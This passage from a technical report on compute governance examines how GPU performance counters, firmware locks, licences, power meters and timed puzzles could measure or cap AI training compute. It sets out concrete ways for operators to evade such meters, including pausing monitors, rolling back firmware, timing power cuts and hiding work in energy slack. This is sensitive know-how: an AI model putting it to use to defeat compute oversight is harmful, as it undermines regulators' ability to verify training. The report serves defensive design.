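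Alibaba Cloud designed the pause function for people tuning their own programs, and recommends using it at off-peak hours because a pause can cause missed or false alerts. Pausing is harmless for hourly billing. But an ordinary user with no control over the host can switch collection off for up to 600 seconds out of every 660, or 91% of the time. Anyone basing a usage meter on such a service would first have to remove customers' ability to pause it.

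### Counters that keep running

NVIDIA introduced a newer interface, GPU Performance Monitoring (GPM), with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. According to NVIDIA's *GPM Functions*, a program samples the counters, waits more than 100 milliseconds, samples them again, and then calls a function that uses the two samples to calculate metrics for the time between them.

The counters keep adding between samples, so it doesn't matter when the program takes them. For the tensor core that is busy one second in four, two samples four seconds apart would differ by one second's worth of busy cycles, and the result would be 25% wherever the busy second fell, provided the clock speed stayed constant. GPM also captures all of its metrics together. DCGM uses GPM on Hopper and later chips. It still sorts the metrics into groups there, but NVIDIA explains that this is only for consistency with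 older chips and that users can watch all of the groups at once.

Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) at RWTH Aachen University in Germany reported in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* that they had observed no interference between GPM and either DCGM or the Nsight profilers. The slides from their January talk don't describe a separate experiment on this point, so this observation is better read as experience from regular use than as proof that no conflict can occur.

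Wassermann and colleagues collected GPM readings once a minute for four weeks on a working cluster of 52 servers with four H100s each, and compared them with the chips' power consumption, measured by a separate counter. Power is a useful cross-check because a chip usually draws more of it when doing more work. The overall utilisation figure from nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's standard command-line tool, had a correlation of 0.79 with power. GPM's version reached 0.86, which they attribute to its use of running counters rather than the samples nvidia-smi relies on. SM utilisation had the highest correlation, at 0.95.

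Users can also read GPM metrics through nvidia-smi, but the values arrive one interval late. In their test with readings 90 seconds apart, data transfers to and from the host appeared one reading late. This makes no difference to a monthly total, but it could put work in the wrong period if a licence expired during the delay.

According to the slides, programs can't retrieve the raw counter values directly. But NVIDIA's *GPM Enums*, which lists everything the interface can report, includes running totals: cycles elapsed "since reboot", cycles in which the blocks were active, and cycles of tensor activity, with separate figures for half-precision, double-precision and integer tensor work. NVIDIA may have added these totals after the version the Aachen team used.

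These totals are the closest match in NVIDIA's documentation to the count a usage meter needs, but an examiner would have to clear up several details first. The list has no separate total for FP8 or TF32, which the H100 processes at different rates from FP16. It also doesn't specify whether a total is the sum over all the processor blocks or the average per block, and on an H100 the two differ by a factor of 132. Because the totals only count from the last reboot, someone has to save them before each reboot and add the saved totals together.

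GPM also has an off switch, a function that turns "streaming" on or off. Another function reports the current state. In its documentation for these functions, NVIDIA doesn't explain what happens to the counters when streaming is off or whether the caller needs administrator rights. The errors listed for the on/off function don't include one for missing permission, which is only weak evidence that any user can call it. A test on a real chip would answer both questions.

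### What a changing clock does to the percentages

The Aachen team found that SM utilisation sometimes exceeded overall GPU utilisation. They hadn't expected this, since a processor block can't be active when the GPU is idle. It happened because GPU utilisation is a fraction of time, while SM utilisation is a fraction of clock cycles, and the GPU has fewer cycles per second when it slows its clock.

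Suppose an H100 works for five seconds at 1,980 MHz with every block active, then idles for five seconds at 345 MHz. It completes 9.9 × 10^9 cycles while working and 1.7 × 10^9 while idle. GPU utilisation is 50%, because the chip was busy half the time. SM utilisation is 85%, because the blocks were active in 85% of the cycles. Both figures are correct, but multiplying the 85% by the peak rate and the ten seconds overstates the work by 70%.

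An administrator can avoid the problem by locking the clock at one speed, but this wastes energy or slows the chip down. Wassermann and colleagues instead corrected the readings afterwards, using clock speeds that nvidia-smi had sampled over the same period. In their example, a GPU is running a program 60% of the time and its SM utilisation is 30%. Simply dividing one by the other would suggest that the blocks were active 50% of the time while the program ran. But two of the ten clock samples are low, at 345 and 900 MHz, and must come from periods when the GPU was inactive. The team assumes that the clock runs at 2,000 MHz when the GPU is awake but has no work. From this they calculate that it averaged 1,850 MHz while the program was running and 1,634.5 MHz over the whole period. The corrected figure is:

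(1,634.5 × 0.30) / (1,850 × 0.60) = 0.44, or 44%

The numerator is the number of cycles in which the blocks were active, and the denominator is the total number of cycles during the program's run.

The team tested the correction against Nsight Compute measurements on a quantum chemistry program and two sets of standard supercomputing benchmarks, each on a single GPU. They ran the chemistry program once, for about 27 minutes, and repeated the benchmarks until each job had lasted at least two hours.

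| Metric | Average gap before correction | Average gap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| SM utilisation | 28.35 points | 2.31 points |
| SM occupancy | 8.74 points | 0.95 points |

The uncorrected gap is far larger than the errors Pedersen and colleagues found when they estimated FLOP from tensor activity, but they had already adjusted for clock speed. The Aachen result shows how much that adjustment can matter on jobs with idle periods. It is limited evidence for AI work because none of the test programs trains a neural network and the comparison covers only the two SM metrics. The team's slides show that tensor utilisation depends on the clock in the same way, but do not include a test of whether the correction works equally well for it.

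The correction also introduces a weakness, because it relies on clock samples that come through the driver, which the administrator controls. A total of busy cycles avoids this because it needs no clock correction.

### A checklist for the examiner

For each metric, an examiner should first write down the exact event it counts and what that count is divided by, because many of the errors above come from definitions. The examiner should then ask who can reselect, pause, reset or rescale the metric at each level of software that handles it.

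| | Monitoring service, such as DCGM | Driver and its settings | Firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reselect** | Does the service switch events by itself in order to multiplex? | Who has permission to use the counters, and is the older driver setting open to everyone? | Can an update change which event a metric's name refers to? |
| **Pause** | Who can call pause, how many GPUs does it cover, and do the gaps appear as blanks or zeroes? | Who can turn GPM streaming off, and does counting stop when they do? | Does the chip keep counting when no driver is loaded? |
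| **Reset** | Who can delete or overwrite the stored readings? | Which kind of reboot clears the totals: the host's, the chip's or both? | Does any copy of the total survive a power cut? |
| **Rescale** | What factor does the service apply when it multiplexes, and does it correct for clock speed? | Who can set the clock, and where do the clock readings come from? | Does the firmware keep the raw total or only a converted figure? |

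For example, when tensor activity on an A100 is read through DCGM, DCGM chooses the counters and may multiplex them if a user asks for conflicting metrics. The administrator, and anyone they give access, can use a profiler that competes for the same counters. Pausing collection blanks the metric on every GPU that the host engine watches. There is no running total to reset, but whoever stores the readings can lose them. The metric's scale depends on a clock speed that the administrator can set. In every row, an examiner would find at least one way for the administrator to interfere.

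The H100's total of tensor-active cycles works better. GPM collects all its metrics at once, so users don't have to choose between events. Pausing DCGM to run a profiler should leave the total intact, because the chip holds it and DCGM only reads it. An examiner should confirm this by comparing the total before and after a pause during a known workload. The calculation also doesn't depend on clock speed. However, a reboot still clears the total, and the administrator can still replace the driver that delivers it.

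Public documents will leave some boxes empty, especially in the firmware column. An examiner can fill some of them by running a matrix multiplication of known size, rebooting the machine or switching streaming off, and seeing what happens to the count. These tests cannot show how a future firmware update will behave, so the examiner has to rely on the manufacturer for that column.

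## Locking the existing monitors

The H100 keeps a running total of tensor-active cycles. The remaining weaknesses in this monitor are in software and settings, so a manufacturer could fix many of them and produce a locked monitor by sending new firmware to chips it has already sold.

### Five changes to the firmware

The manufacturer first reserves a few counters for the meter, so profilers and monitoring tools can no longer use them. An H100 would need one for elapsed cycles and one for tensor-active cycles in each number format. Engineers can't use reserved counters for tuning, so the manufacturer should reserve as few as possible. Reserving counters is more disruptive on chips that can't collect all their metrics at once. If a meter permanently occupied the tensor-activity group on a T4, nobody could measure FP16 or FP64 activity on that chip's general-purpose cores.

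The firmware, not the driver, then sets the event selectors by copying their values from its own signed code each time the chip starts. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the hardware prevents anyone from changing the signed firmware between loading and the next reset, so an operator without the signing key can't change which event is counted.

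The chip must also refuse later writes from the host. A host controls a GPU by writing to registers, which are small storage cells with fixed addresses. A hardware filter can reject any write that would pause or clear a reserved counter or change what it measures. The filter has to cover indirect routes too, because the driver can ask firmware to change a register, and most servers have a separate management controller through which technicians can reach the GPU. The host can still be allowed to read the counter, since seeing the total doesn't let an operator lower it.

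Next, the firmware adds its version number, the selector values and the filter's state to the chip's attestation, and the recipient compares them with the values the manufacturer has published. Only newer chips support this step. NVIDIA has authenticated the firmware on its data-centre GPUs since the V100, but it didn't introduce attested boot, in which the chip reports what it loaded, until the H100's generation. An A100 could run the locked firmware but couldn't prove it to a remote recipient in the same way.

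The last change is to number the signed readings and give each one an opening and a closing total. Suppose a recipient gets readings 41 and 43, and 41 closes at 6.0 × 10^14 busy cycles while 43 opens at 6.9 × 10^14. The missing reading covered 9 × 10^13 cycles, or about 14 hours of fully busy tensor cores at their top clock speed of 1,830 MHz. The operator has hidden when the work happened, but the recipient can still calculate how much there was. Both the total and the reading number must be stored in memory that keeps its contents through a power cut and that the host can't write to.

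| Change | Whom it stops | Whom it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the counters | An ordinary user whose profiler would take them over | A host administrator, who can still write to their registers |
| Set the selectors in signed firmware | An administrator who would choose the event through the driver at start-up | An administrator who rewrites the selector later, and the holder of the signing key |
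| Refuse writes from the host | An administrator who would reselect, pause or clear the counters | The key holder, and a person who disturbs the voltage to make the chip skip the filter |
| Attest the settings | An administrator who runs older firmware or switches the lock off, because the recipient can see it | The key holder, who can sign firmware that reports false settings, and a person who extracts the chip's private key |
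| Number the readings | An administrator who withholds or repeats a reading | An administrator who stops reporting altogether, and a person who cuts the power before the chip saves its total |

None of these changes stops a user from moving work to circuits the meter doesn't count. The recipient also has to decide what to do about a chip that stops reporting, since it may be broken, switched off or doing work its operator doesn't want to report.

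### What confidential computing already closes

NVIDIA has already built a filter of this kind for confidential computing, which protects a customer's programs and data from whoever runs the machine. The customer's software runs in a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts, and the software encrypts everything it sends to the GPU. The H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing.

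When an H100 is in full confidential mode, its performance counters are off because, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, an observer could use them to infer what a program is doing. According to an article in ACM Queue, the hardware enforces this, and the host can reach only a small part of the chip's registers. At start-up, the firmware wipes the GPU's memory, then sets up the firewall, and only then opens the connection to the host, so the host has no chance to write to the GPU before the firewall is in place.

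NVIDIA offers a separate mode, CC-DevTools, that unblocks the counters so developers can tune their programs, while keeping the data paths encrypted. According to ACM Queue, the attestation report shows when a GPU is in this mode, and NVIDIA's release notes add that a GPU started in it fails attestation. A remote customer can therefore tell whether someone has opened the counters on a particular chip, which the recipient of a usage meter's readings would also need to know.

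This is good evidence that a manufacturer can stop the host from reading counters on chips already in data centres. It is weaker evidence that a locked monitor would work, because NVIDIA turned the counters off, and a meter needs them to keep running but be readable only by firmware. Outsiders can't easily check whether the H100 allows that. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) found in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that most components of the confidential mode are proprietary. They worked out what each security processor does by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents.

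The host can also turn the mode off by sending a command and resetting the GPU, after which the chip runs with none of the protections. This is acceptable in confidential computing because the customer checks the attestation first and can refuse to send any data. With a usage meter, no one has a similar chance to stop the work before it runs. The operator could switch the lock off, do the work and switch it back on, so the firmware would have to make the lock permanent or record every period spent without it.

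Confidential computing is also designed to treat the customer as trusted. Gu and colleagues point out that the customer's virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU. But a customer training a model close to a legal threshold would gain from a low count, so a locked monitor must hold against the virtual machine as well as the host.

A meter that reserves a few counters and encrypts only its own reports would avoid most of the drawbacks of confidential mode. In NVIDIA's early release, encryption limited traffic between CPU and GPU to about 4 gigabytes per second, although arithmetic ran at full speed. NVIDIA also warns that the mode's firewalls block developer tools such as Nsight Systems.

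### Petrie's licence

A locked count can also control the chip. In Petrie's 2024 licensing scheme, the chip stops working when its allowance of clock cycles runs out. Each licence names the chip and states its allowance and a licence number, and the regulator signs it with a private key. The matching public key is stored in the chip's firmware, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects the key from changes.

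When the chip starts, it looks for a licence in memory that keeps its contents without power. It checks that:

- the licence names this chip;
- the licence number is higher than any it has used before;
- the allowance is reasonable, for example not negative;
- the signature matches the regulator's key.

If a licence passes, the chip records the licence's number as used, adds its cycles to the chip's allowance and starts work. It then subtracts each cycle as it elapses. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence, and it does not compute without one.

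The simplest attack is to load older firmware that has no licensing. The manufacturer signed that firmware, so a signature check alone would accept it. Petrie relies on rollback protection, a stored minimum version number that can only rise. Once an owner has installed the new firmware and raised the minimum, the chip rejects everything older. Petrie wants the chip to attest to that number, because otherwise a regulator would have to trust the owner that the old firmware no longer runs.

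An attacker could also try to reuse a licence. If the chip kept a signed list of used licences in ordinary flash memory, the attacker could copy the memory before using a licence and restore the old, correctly signed list afterwards. Petrie therefore suggests recording used licences in eFuses, tiny links on the chip that it can blow once and never restore. He estimates that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare eFuses.

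That limit affects the size of a licence. Petrie's example licence of 10^15 cycles would last an H100 just under six days at top speed. If each licence used up one fuse, a hundred fuses would last about 19 months. Licences three times as large would make the fuses last nearly five years, but the chip in Petrie's basic design loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so a badly timed power cut could then wipe out more than 17 days of computing instead of six. Keeping the unused allowance would require memory that only the chip can rewrite.

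The loss is safe for the regulator because it never gives an operator extra cycles, but it gives paying customers a strong reason to object to the scheme. Petrie's fallback for chips with no secure memory doesn't use stored licences. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data, and the regulator signs that request. The owner can't reuse an old approval because it doesn't match the new random data.

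Other attacks depend on details that Petrie couldn't see from outside. Someone might use the chip in a way that avoids the comparison between meter and allowance, or might disable the halt. He proposes tying the comparison to operations that occur often and are hard to switch off, but for the halt he says only that the defence depends on how engineers build it. To guard against stolen keys, he suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, so that one stolen key isn't enough. That doesn't help if the manufacturer's firmware key leaks or an employee adds a back door.

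Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about 3 months and a sturdier version about 6, and he hoped for deployment within a year. He called the estimates rough because chip designs are secret. NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the H100 describes secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation, so he inferred that the chip had the essential features, but he wasn't sure how much secure memory was free.

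More than two years later, there is no public sign that anyone has built it, though a manufacturer could have a private prototype. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write that trustworthy counter readings depend on tamper-resistant ways of reading the counters and on attested monitoring firmware that "do not yet exist". Petrie's estimate of the engineering time could still be right, since no law has required a chipmaker to start.

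### A lock that its maker opened

Petrie expected his firmware to be simpler than NVIDIA's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, because a licence doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another. The mining limit is also the best available example of how a software lock fails.

Cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards in early 2021, and NVIDIA wanted to keep some for gamers. In February it released the GeForce RTX 3060, which detected Ethereum mining and halved the mining speed. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter*, NVIDIA had stressed that the limit wasn't just "a driver thing". The limit relied on signature checks of both the driver and the card's firmware, the BIOS.

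In March NVIDIA released driver 470.05 to developers and to people who test early versions of Windows. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that the driver lacked part of the code that slowed mining. Two German technology sites found that their cards mined at full speed with it. NVIDIA confirmed that it had accidentally included code meant for internal development, and withdrew the driver.

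Withdrawing the driver didn't help much. It had a genuine NVIDIA signature, so the cards accepted it, and it had no expiry date. Anyone with a copy could keep using it and pass it on. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while large mining firms preferred Linux, and because some other checks still worked.

A lock that relies on signed software can fail without anyone breaking the cryptography. A signature proves who released the software, not that it does what its maker intended, so a mistake in any release the maker has ever signed could reopen the counters. If each release had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 50 releases did would be about 40%.

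A locked monitor could reduce the risk by leaving the driver out of the lock, since chipmakers update drivers often and drivers contain a great deal of code. Faulty firmware would still be a risk. Rollback protection can block a faulty version only after the owner installs a newer one that raises the minimum, and a miner with a working driver had no reason to install anything. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* has an example of such a one-way update. Once an eight-GPU Hopper server has firmware 1.8.0 or later, NVIDIA doesn't support going back to 1.7.1 or earlier. It's unclear from the wording whether the hardware refuses the old version or NVIDIA just won't help anyone who installs it.

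A regulator that issues licences has more leverage than NVIDIA had over miners, because it can refuse to license any chip whose attestation shows the faulty version. The chip then stops when its current allowance runs out. With a meter that only reports, the recipient can reject readings from that version, but the operator can keep using the chip.

### Comparing several meters

Petrie recommends putting several meters on the same chip so that a recipient who can't fully trust one count can compare it with others. If someone cuts the wire that signals tensor activity, the busy count stops rising while memory traffic and power draw stay high, and the firmware can treat the mismatch as tampering.

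The comparison catches large errors better than small ones. Memory traffic per FLOP varies so much between honest jobs that a count 10% too low would rarely look odd. Power tracks the FLOP count more closely, as the Aachen team's readings showed, but those came from ordinary jobs with nobody trying to mislead the meter. All these readings pass through the same firmware, so whoever holds the signing key can falsify them consistently. Detecting that requires a check from outside the chip.

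### Measuring power from outside

A meter on the cable that feeds a server doesn't rely on the chip's firmware. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much hidden computing such a meter could miss if the operator tried to fool it. They assume the verifier can trust the meter and can confirm by other means that the declared work ran in the declared number format.

Every operation takes energy, so the total energy limits the total work. But the energy per operation varies, and the operator controls it. On an A100, an FP16 operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. An operator can do the declared work with numbers that take little energy, let the verifier assume numbers that take more, and use the difference for hidden work. The hidden work can use 8-bit integer operations, which take as little as 0.51 picojoules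 each. The chip's idle power also varied by about 41 watts, which leaves more room for hidden work.

Take one second on an A100, which can do at most 3.12 × 10^14 FP16 operations in that time. Suppose the operator declares 42% of that, or 1.31 × 10^14 operations:

energy the verifier must allow for: 1.31 × 10^14 × 2.19 pJ = 287 J

energy the declared work really used: 1.31 × 10^14 × 1.10 pJ = 144 J

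slack, including idle power: 287 − 144 + 41 = 184 J

hidden operations: 184 J / 0.51 pJ = about 3.6 × 10^14

The hidden work is 1.16 times what the whole chip could do in a second in the declared format. It fits into the remaining 58% of the second because the A100 does 8-bit integer operations at twice the rate of FP16 ones. Declaring less work gives the operator less energy to account for the hidden work, and declaring more leaves less time for it, so the worst case is a declared share of 42%.

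This is an upper limit that assumes the operator reaches every favourable extreme at once. Kimpson and colleagues also built a real attack. They ran an honest job on numbers that take more energy to process, then a cheating job that did the same declared work on numbers that take less, adding hidden 8-bit work until the total energy matched. The declared work used 21.6% of the chip's capacity, and the hidden work used another 41%.

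The limit falls as the verifier learns more or assumes more about the cheater. Each row in this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier can also rely on | Most hidden work, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The cost of the declared work, measured by running it again at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles one of two transformer layers that the team measured | 0.071 |
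| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

The last figure looks good but depends on demanding conditions. The two transformer layers are examples, and other useful work could use less energy per operation. Rerunning the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, because the voltage and therefore the energy per operation change with it. Without the clock speed, Kimpson and colleagues put the limit at about 1, little better than before. They list an attested clock reading from the chip, clocks locked by the facility and an antenna that picks up the chip's emissions as possible sources, but say that none can be deployed yet. If the attested reading came from firmware whose signing key the operator might control, the outside check would depend on the thing it was meant to check.

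The measurements also come from a single GPU model. The team couldn't fix the clock speed, and they read the energy from the chip's own counter, which is acceptable in a laboratory but not in an inspection. An external meter would also pick up cooling and power-conversion losses, which widen the slack. Spreading work across thousands of chips gives an operator further choices, and the team leaves the limit for a whole facility as an open problem.

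### Testing the chip with timed puzzles

A verifier can send a chip a task and time the answer instead of measuring the chip's work. A busy chip answers late because other work competes for the same circuits. Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues built four such tests and ran them on T4 and H100 GPUs. The first repeatedly computes hashes, which occupies memory and general-purpose cores. The second is a long chain of calculations that the chip can't do in parallel. The third multiplies large matrices on the tensor cores. The fourth checks whether a block of random data is still in the GPU's own memory.

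Other workloads affected all the tests. On the T4, the hash puzzles took longer when a language model was running alongside them, and a model using about 9 gigabytes of memory slowed them more than one using 2. On the H100, larger language models also delayed the matrix puzzle more.

The memory test gave the clearest result. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data, then at unpredictable moments asks for a hash that depends on that data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. When the team ran a model too large for the remaining space, part of the data spilled into the host's memory, causing this delay.

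A late answer can show that a chip is doing something it shouldn't, but not how many FLOP the other work involved or what happened between tests. The three puzzles that run continuously also use power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test has almost no effect on speed or power use, but it takes up three-quarters of the 80 gigabytes of memory on a standard H100, which few developers would give up during a training run.

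Monfared and colleagues leave error rates for future work. Their histograms show well-separated timings, but a regulator would need to know how often a compliant chip fails and how often a noncompliant one passes. An operator could also use another GPU to answer the puzzles. The team adds a fingerprint, based on small rounding differences, that ties an answer to one model of GPU but can't distinguish between GPUs of that model. This is a serious gap for a usage meter, because an idle H100 could answer for a busy one. The verifier can make this expensive by testing every chip at once, so the operator needs a spare for each busy chip.

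## Designing hardwired counters

A locked monitor still contains controls for pausing its counters and changing which signals they count, so its security depends on the firmware that blocks access to those controls. Designers of a new chip can leave the controls out and wire each counter to a single signal, but a counter wired to the wrong signal can't be corrected once the chip is made.

The calculations below use the H100 as an example. It has 132 processor blocks, each of which performs 4,096 FLOP per busy FP16 cycle.

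### Where to tap the execution unit

A scheduler chooses a tensor-core instruction, a decoder turns it into control signals, the multipliers do the arithmetic, and the chip stores the result. Designers can attach the counter's wire, called a tap, at any of these stages.

A tap at the scheduler is convenient because scheduling happens in one place, but it misses any work that reaches the tensor core by another route, such as a test mode. A tap on the signal that lets numbers into the multipliers is safer because the multipliers can't work without it. However, this part of the chip is crowded and has little time to spare in each clock cycle. Designers can ease the timing by copying the signal into a storage cell and counting the copy one cycle later, which doesn't change the total.

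The counter should also read the number format from the control signals that configure the multipliers, because an operator could falsify a label that the software supplies. For each busy cycle, the circuit could then add 1 to a single total for TF32, 2 for FP16 or 4 for FP8. Keeping a separate total for each format would take more storage, but it would let a regulator decide later how much each format should count.

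The choice of clock for a counter also matters, because chips save power by stopping the clock to idle circuits. According to the OpenHW Foundation's *Performance Counters*, all the counters on the CV32E40P, an open-source processor core, run on a clock that sleep instructions can stop. If a counter of busy cycles shared its clock with the tensor core, stopping that clock would be harmless, because the tensor core would stop too. If software could stop the counter's clock separately, it could pause the count while the tensor core kept working.

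### Operations issued or completed

A processor can start more operations than it finishes. Many CPUs predict which way a program will branch, start work on that path, and discard the results if the prediction was wrong. NVIDIA's *Measuring Workload Performance with Hardware Performance Counters*, a guide to its Grace CPU, lists separate events for operations executed and operations retired, meaning that the processor kept their results. If a processor executes 1.25 billion operations and retires 1 billion, a count at the start is 25% higher than a count at the end. The guide's FLOP formulas use the events for executed operations, so they include discarded work.

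GPUs generally don't execute instructions speculatively like this, so a tensor core should finish nearly as many operations as it starts. The two counts can still differ when an error or a reset interrupts a program. Counting at the start then counts unfinished work against the operator, while counting at the end gives the operator a reason to seek ways to keep results from operations that never officially finished. Counting at the start is therefore safer if the operator may be dishonest. A usage allowance has to be counted at the start anyway, because the chip must check it before doing the work.

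Designers also have to define what counts as one operation. On Grace, a fused multiply-add counts as two, and an instruction adds to the count only for its active lanes. AMD's definition of its matrix counters left open whether a fused multiply-add counts as one operation or two.

According to Microchip's *Hardware Performance Monitor*, a counter reading may or may not include instructions that are still in progress or have only just retired. This hardly matters for a usage meter. Even if every block on the example chip had a thousand busy cycles of work in progress, the total would be off by 5.4 × 10^8 FLOP, about half a microsecond of work at the peak rate.

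### Adding up 132 local counts

Each block produces its own busy signal, but a meter needs one total for the chip. The most direct method is to run a wire from each block to a central circuit that adds the 132 signals every cycle. This gives an exact total, but the wires are long and each must carry a new value almost two billion times a second.

Alternatively, each block could keep its own full-size counter, and firmware could read all 132 and add them up. This would simplify the wiring, but the total would depend on firmware, which the designers were trying to keep out of the count.

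A compromise is to give each block a small counter that sends one pulse to the centre each time it fills up. An 8-bit counter fills after 256 busy cycles, so each wire carries at most about 7 million pulses a second. The central circuit adds 256 for every pulse. A power cut loses whatever remains in the small counters, at most 255 cycles per block:

255 × 132 × 4,096 = 1.4 × 10^8 FLOP

That is about a seventh of a microsecond of work at full speed, so nobody would cut the power to gain it.

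Adding up the counts in one place also gives a physical attacker a single target. Cutting the wire after the adder removes the whole count, while cutting the wire from one block removes less than 1% of it. Designers can place a second adder elsewhere on the chip and have the meter report a fault when the two totals differ.

### How wide to make the counter

A counter with a given number of bits eventually runs out of values and starts again from zero. The time this takes is the number of values divided by the rate of counting. For a 64-bit counter of single FLOP, it is:

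2^64 / (9.89 × 10^14 per second) = 18,650 seconds, or about 5.2 hours

| What the counter counts | Width | Time to overflow at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Single FLOP in FP16, at 989 TFLOP/s | 64 bits | 5.2 hours |
| Single FLOP in FP16, at 989 TFLOP/s | 80 bits | 39 years |
| Clock cycles, at 1.98 GHz | 40 bits | 9.3 minutes |
| Clock cycles, at 1.98 GHz | 48 bits | 39.5 hours |
| Clock cycles, at 1.98 GHz | 64 bits | 295 years |

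Each extra bit doubles the time a FLOP counter takes to overflow, so the simplest fix is to widen the counter from 64 to 80 bits. An 80-bit counter would take about 19 years to overflow in FP8, far longer than an AI chip stays in service. The wider addition takes longer because a carry may have to pass through every bit, but designers can split the counter and update the upper part a cycle later.

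Counting in larger units also works. If one unit is 540,672 FLOP, the work of the whole chip in one busy FP16 cycle, a 64-bit counter would take about 320 years to overflow. The small counters in the blocks can hold the remainder, so the total loses no precision.

A meter could also keep a narrow counter and read it often. If a reading is lower than the previous one, the counter has overflowed, and the reader adds the counter's full range. This works only if the counter overflows at most once between readings. An operator who can delay the readings of a 64-bit FLOP counter could hide about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP with each additional overflow. Frequent reading is therefore acceptable if a protected circuit on the chip does it, but not if the driver does.

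A counter of any width can stop at its highest value instead of returning to zero. It won't count any later work, but the recipient can see that it is full, whereas a counter that had returned to zero could show a believable low number. A counter that tracks a remaining allowance by counting down must stop at zero, because an ordinary 48-bit counter that subtracts 1 from zero jumps to 2^48 − 1, which would give the operator a new allowance of 281 trillion operations.

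Software can also misread a wide counter if it reads the count in pieces. Some processors deliver a 64-bit count as two 32-bit halves, and at 1.98 GHz the lower half overflows every 2.2 seconds. If it overflows after software reads it but before software reads the upper half, the result is about 4.3 billion cycles too high. A meter avoids this by copying the entire count into a separate register in one cycle and reading the copy.

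### Leaving out the write path

Counters made for performance tuning have to be writable. Profilers such as Linux's perf find slow code by setting a counter to interrupt the program when it overflows, then recording which instruction the program had reached. To get an interrupt after a million events, software loads a 48-bit counter with 2^48 minus one million.

A usage meter doesn't need to let software set its count. Its storage cells can have a single input, their own previous value plus the new count, with no connection through which software could load a number. The designers must also leave out the pause control. RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, lets them include it or leave it out. RISC-V's *Machine Counter Inhibit* (2024) describes a register with one bit for each counter. Setting a bit stops that counter without changing whether software can read it, so a paused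 counter still returns a believable number. Threads running on the same core may share one cycle counter, and any thread that can set the pause bit can then stop the count for all of them. RISC-V's *Smhpm Extension* lets chip designers specify which counters can be paused, so they can leave the control out for a chosen counter and still follow the standard.

Making a counter read-only to ordinary programs isn't enough to secure it. CVA6, an open-source RISC-V core, provides read-only copies of its counters, called shadows, but these protect only the address a program reads from. More privileged software can still pause the underlying counter.

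Factory test circuitry offers a less obvious way to tamper with a counter. Manufacturers usually connect a chip's storage cells into long chains so that test equipment can shift values in and out. Anyone who can use a chain that includes the counter can set the counter to any number. Designers can leave the meter out of the chains, which makes it harder to test for manufacturing faults, or have the factory permanently disable the chains after testing.

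### What may reset the count

Storage cells hold unpredictable values when the power comes on, so something has to set the counter to a known value at that moment. The counter should ignore all other resets, including those that a driver can trigger to recover a GPU from an error. Otherwise an operator could erase the count with an ordinary command.

O'Gara and colleagues would allow a reset when a licence is renewed, but designers could instead never reset the chip's lifetime total. Suppose a chip has done 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP and its owner pays for another 10^21. The regulator signs a licence that lets the chip run until its lifetime total reaches 4.2 × 10^21. Loading that licence twice doesn't raise the ceiling, and an expired licence is useless because the chip has already passed its ceiling. The chip then doesn't need a list of used licences, but it must never lose its total.

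Restoring a saved total after a power cut is also a write, so whoever controls it could restore a lower number. A safer design starts the working counter at zero and never loads the old total into it. The chip reports the stored total plus the working count, and a small circuit periodically adds the working count to the stored total.

### Keeping the count through a power cut

O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total to flash memory at intervals. Saving it hourly for five years would take 43,800 writes, which a meter could spread over several memory locations to limit wear.

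Saving the total once an hour does not by itself protect the count from an operator who controls the power. If the chip saves only after each full hour of running, the operator can cut the power after 59 minutes. At 40% of its peak rate, the chip will have done 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP by then, and none of it will be recorded in flash. The operator can repeat this indefinitely, losing only the time it takes to restart and reload the model.

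One remedy is to round up the total each time the chip starts. With hourly saves, the chip adds the most it could have done in an hour, about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, and writes the new total to flash before it accepts any work. A power cut then can't lower the count, but honest operators' totals are also inflated. For a chip running at 40% of its peak rate, one restart a month adds at most 0.35% to the total, while a restart every day adds up to about 10%. Saving every six minutes would cut both figures to a tenth but needs ten times as many writes. O'Gara and colleagues consider a design without a capacitor unsuitable for an exact count of arithmetic operations, but rounding up is still useful for a licence or a legal threshold, where a small, known overcount is acceptable.

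A capacitor solves the accuracy problem by powering one last save when the supply fails. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker may time a power cut to leave the stored value half-written. To guard against that, the meter can keep two copies, each with a sequence number and a checksum, and always overwrite the older one. If the newer copy is incomplete, the chip uses the other. An attacker with physical access could also remove the capacitor. If the chip is designed to round up whenever it starts without finding a completed save, removing the capacitor only increases the count.

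If the flash is on a separate chip, an attacker could also copy an old record and restore it later. Fuses prevent this because blowing one is irreversible. O'Gara and colleagues suggest blowing one fuse for each increase, but only for rare events such as licence activations. The same idea could protect the FLOP total if each fuse stood for a large amount of work. With one fuse for every 10^21 FLOP, a chip running at 40% of its peak rate would blow one about every 29 days, and 200 fuses would last about 16 years. The chip would reject any flash record below the total implied by the blown fuses, so restoring an old record could hide at most about a month of work.

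### Fixed counters already in use

Several processors already have counters with fixed events. The table compares them with Arm's ordinary configurable monitors.

| Counter | Event fixed? | Protected from the operator? |
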